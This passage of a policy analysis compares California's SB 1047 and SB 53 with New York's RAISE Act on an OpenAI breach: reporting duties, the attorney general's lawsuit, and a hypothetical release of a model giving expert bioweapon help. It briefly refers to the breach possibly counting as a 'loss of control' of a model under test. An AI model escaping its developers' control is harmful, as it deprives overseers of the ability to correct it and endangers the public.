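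| Text | Did OpenAI have to report the breach? | Recipient and deadline | Audit required by 2026? | Main ground for a case about the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (as passed) | Probably | Attorney general, 72 hours | Yes | Lack of reasonable care |
| SB 53 (July 2025) | Probably, if loss of control counted without injury | Attorney general, 15 days | No | Breach of the company's own plan |
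| SB 53 (enacted) | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | No | Breach of the company's own framework |
| RAISE (as passed) | Probably | Attorney general and homeland security division, 72 hours | No | Breach of the company's own plan |
| RAISE (amended) | Probably not | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No | Breach of the company's own framework |

### Enforcement in California since January 2026

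In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The central allegation, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims.

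Public nuisance, a legal doctrine much older than SB 53, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares. Deceptive safety claims can violate general consumer law as well as SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state therefore did not need SB 53 to bring a case of this kind. If California wins, it may regain through the courts part of what it lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047's duty of care. But a judge would apply a general doctrine to AI testing, without SB 1047's list of considerations for deciding whether a developer had been careful enough.

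It is hard to tell how well SB 53 is working. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Incident reports are exempt from the public records law. The first official summary of them is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it will be anonymized.

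### A dangerous model, accurately disclosed

Suppose that a large frontier developer tests a new model and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company knows that the safeguards are weak. It publishes all of this accurately on the day it releases the model. Nobody has used the model in an attack yet.

SB 1047 would almost certainly have forbidden the release. The company might have argued that the model only repeated public information, but expert-level help usually goes well beyond what an ordinary person can find. The company's own published results would have been the state's best evidence that the risk was unreasonable. The company would have had to send the attorney general a signed assessment of the possible harms within 30 days of release. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the model's withdrawal, and could have sought a fine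 if the release already amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

The RAISE Act as passed would probably have forbidden the release too, although the company could have argued that an attack was not a "probable consequence" of it. If that argument failed, the state could have sought a fine immediately.

Under SB 53 as enacted, the release would be illegal only if it broke a commitment in the company's own framework, and the attorney general could then seek a fine.

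Even a company that had made such a commitment could remove it and release the model before the 30-day deadline for publishing the new framework, so the public might learn of the change only after the release. The company would still have to publish its risk assessment by the day of release, and it could not claim to be following a commitment it had dropped.

An employee who works on these risks could warn the attorney general that the release posed a specific and substantial danger to public safety. SB 53 would protect that employee from retaliation even if the company had broken no rule. But the attorney general could not use SB 53 to stop the release and would have to turn to another law, such as public nuisance.

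| Text | Does it forbid the release? | What the state could do before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (as passed) | Yes | Seek a court order; seek a fine if the risk is imminent |
| SB 53 (July 2025) | No, but the company must explain its decision | Seek a fine if the company broke its own plan |
| SB 53 (enacted) | No | Seek a fine if the company broke its own framework |
| RAISE (as passed) | Probably | Seek a court order and a fine |
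| RAISE (amended) | No | Seek a fine if the company broke its own framework |

### How companies might have behaved

It is much harder to say what companies would have done under the stricter texts. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to prevent incidents like this one. A former OpenAI employee thought the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. They may be right, but the breach began with a previously unknown flaw, and staff who thought an alert did not justify stopping a test might not have thought it worth reporting either. The prospect of having to report to the attorney general might have made them more cautious, or might have led the company's lawyers to argue about the definition of an incident.

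Politicians have mostly kept their earlier positions. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considers SB 53 strong but also thinks the breach vindicated his original bill. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better. Newsom's spokesperson said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

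In the biological weapon case, few companies would want to publish such a damning report and release the model on the same day. Even without a ban, bad publicity, pressure from customers and fear of negligence claims might stop them. A company in a close race with a competitor might instead test less thoroughly to have less to disclose. SB 53 makes that easier than SB 1047 would have, because it lets the company choose its tests in its own framework.

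Companies can also promise less, and SB 53 makes a promise enforceable only while it remains in a company's framework. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.
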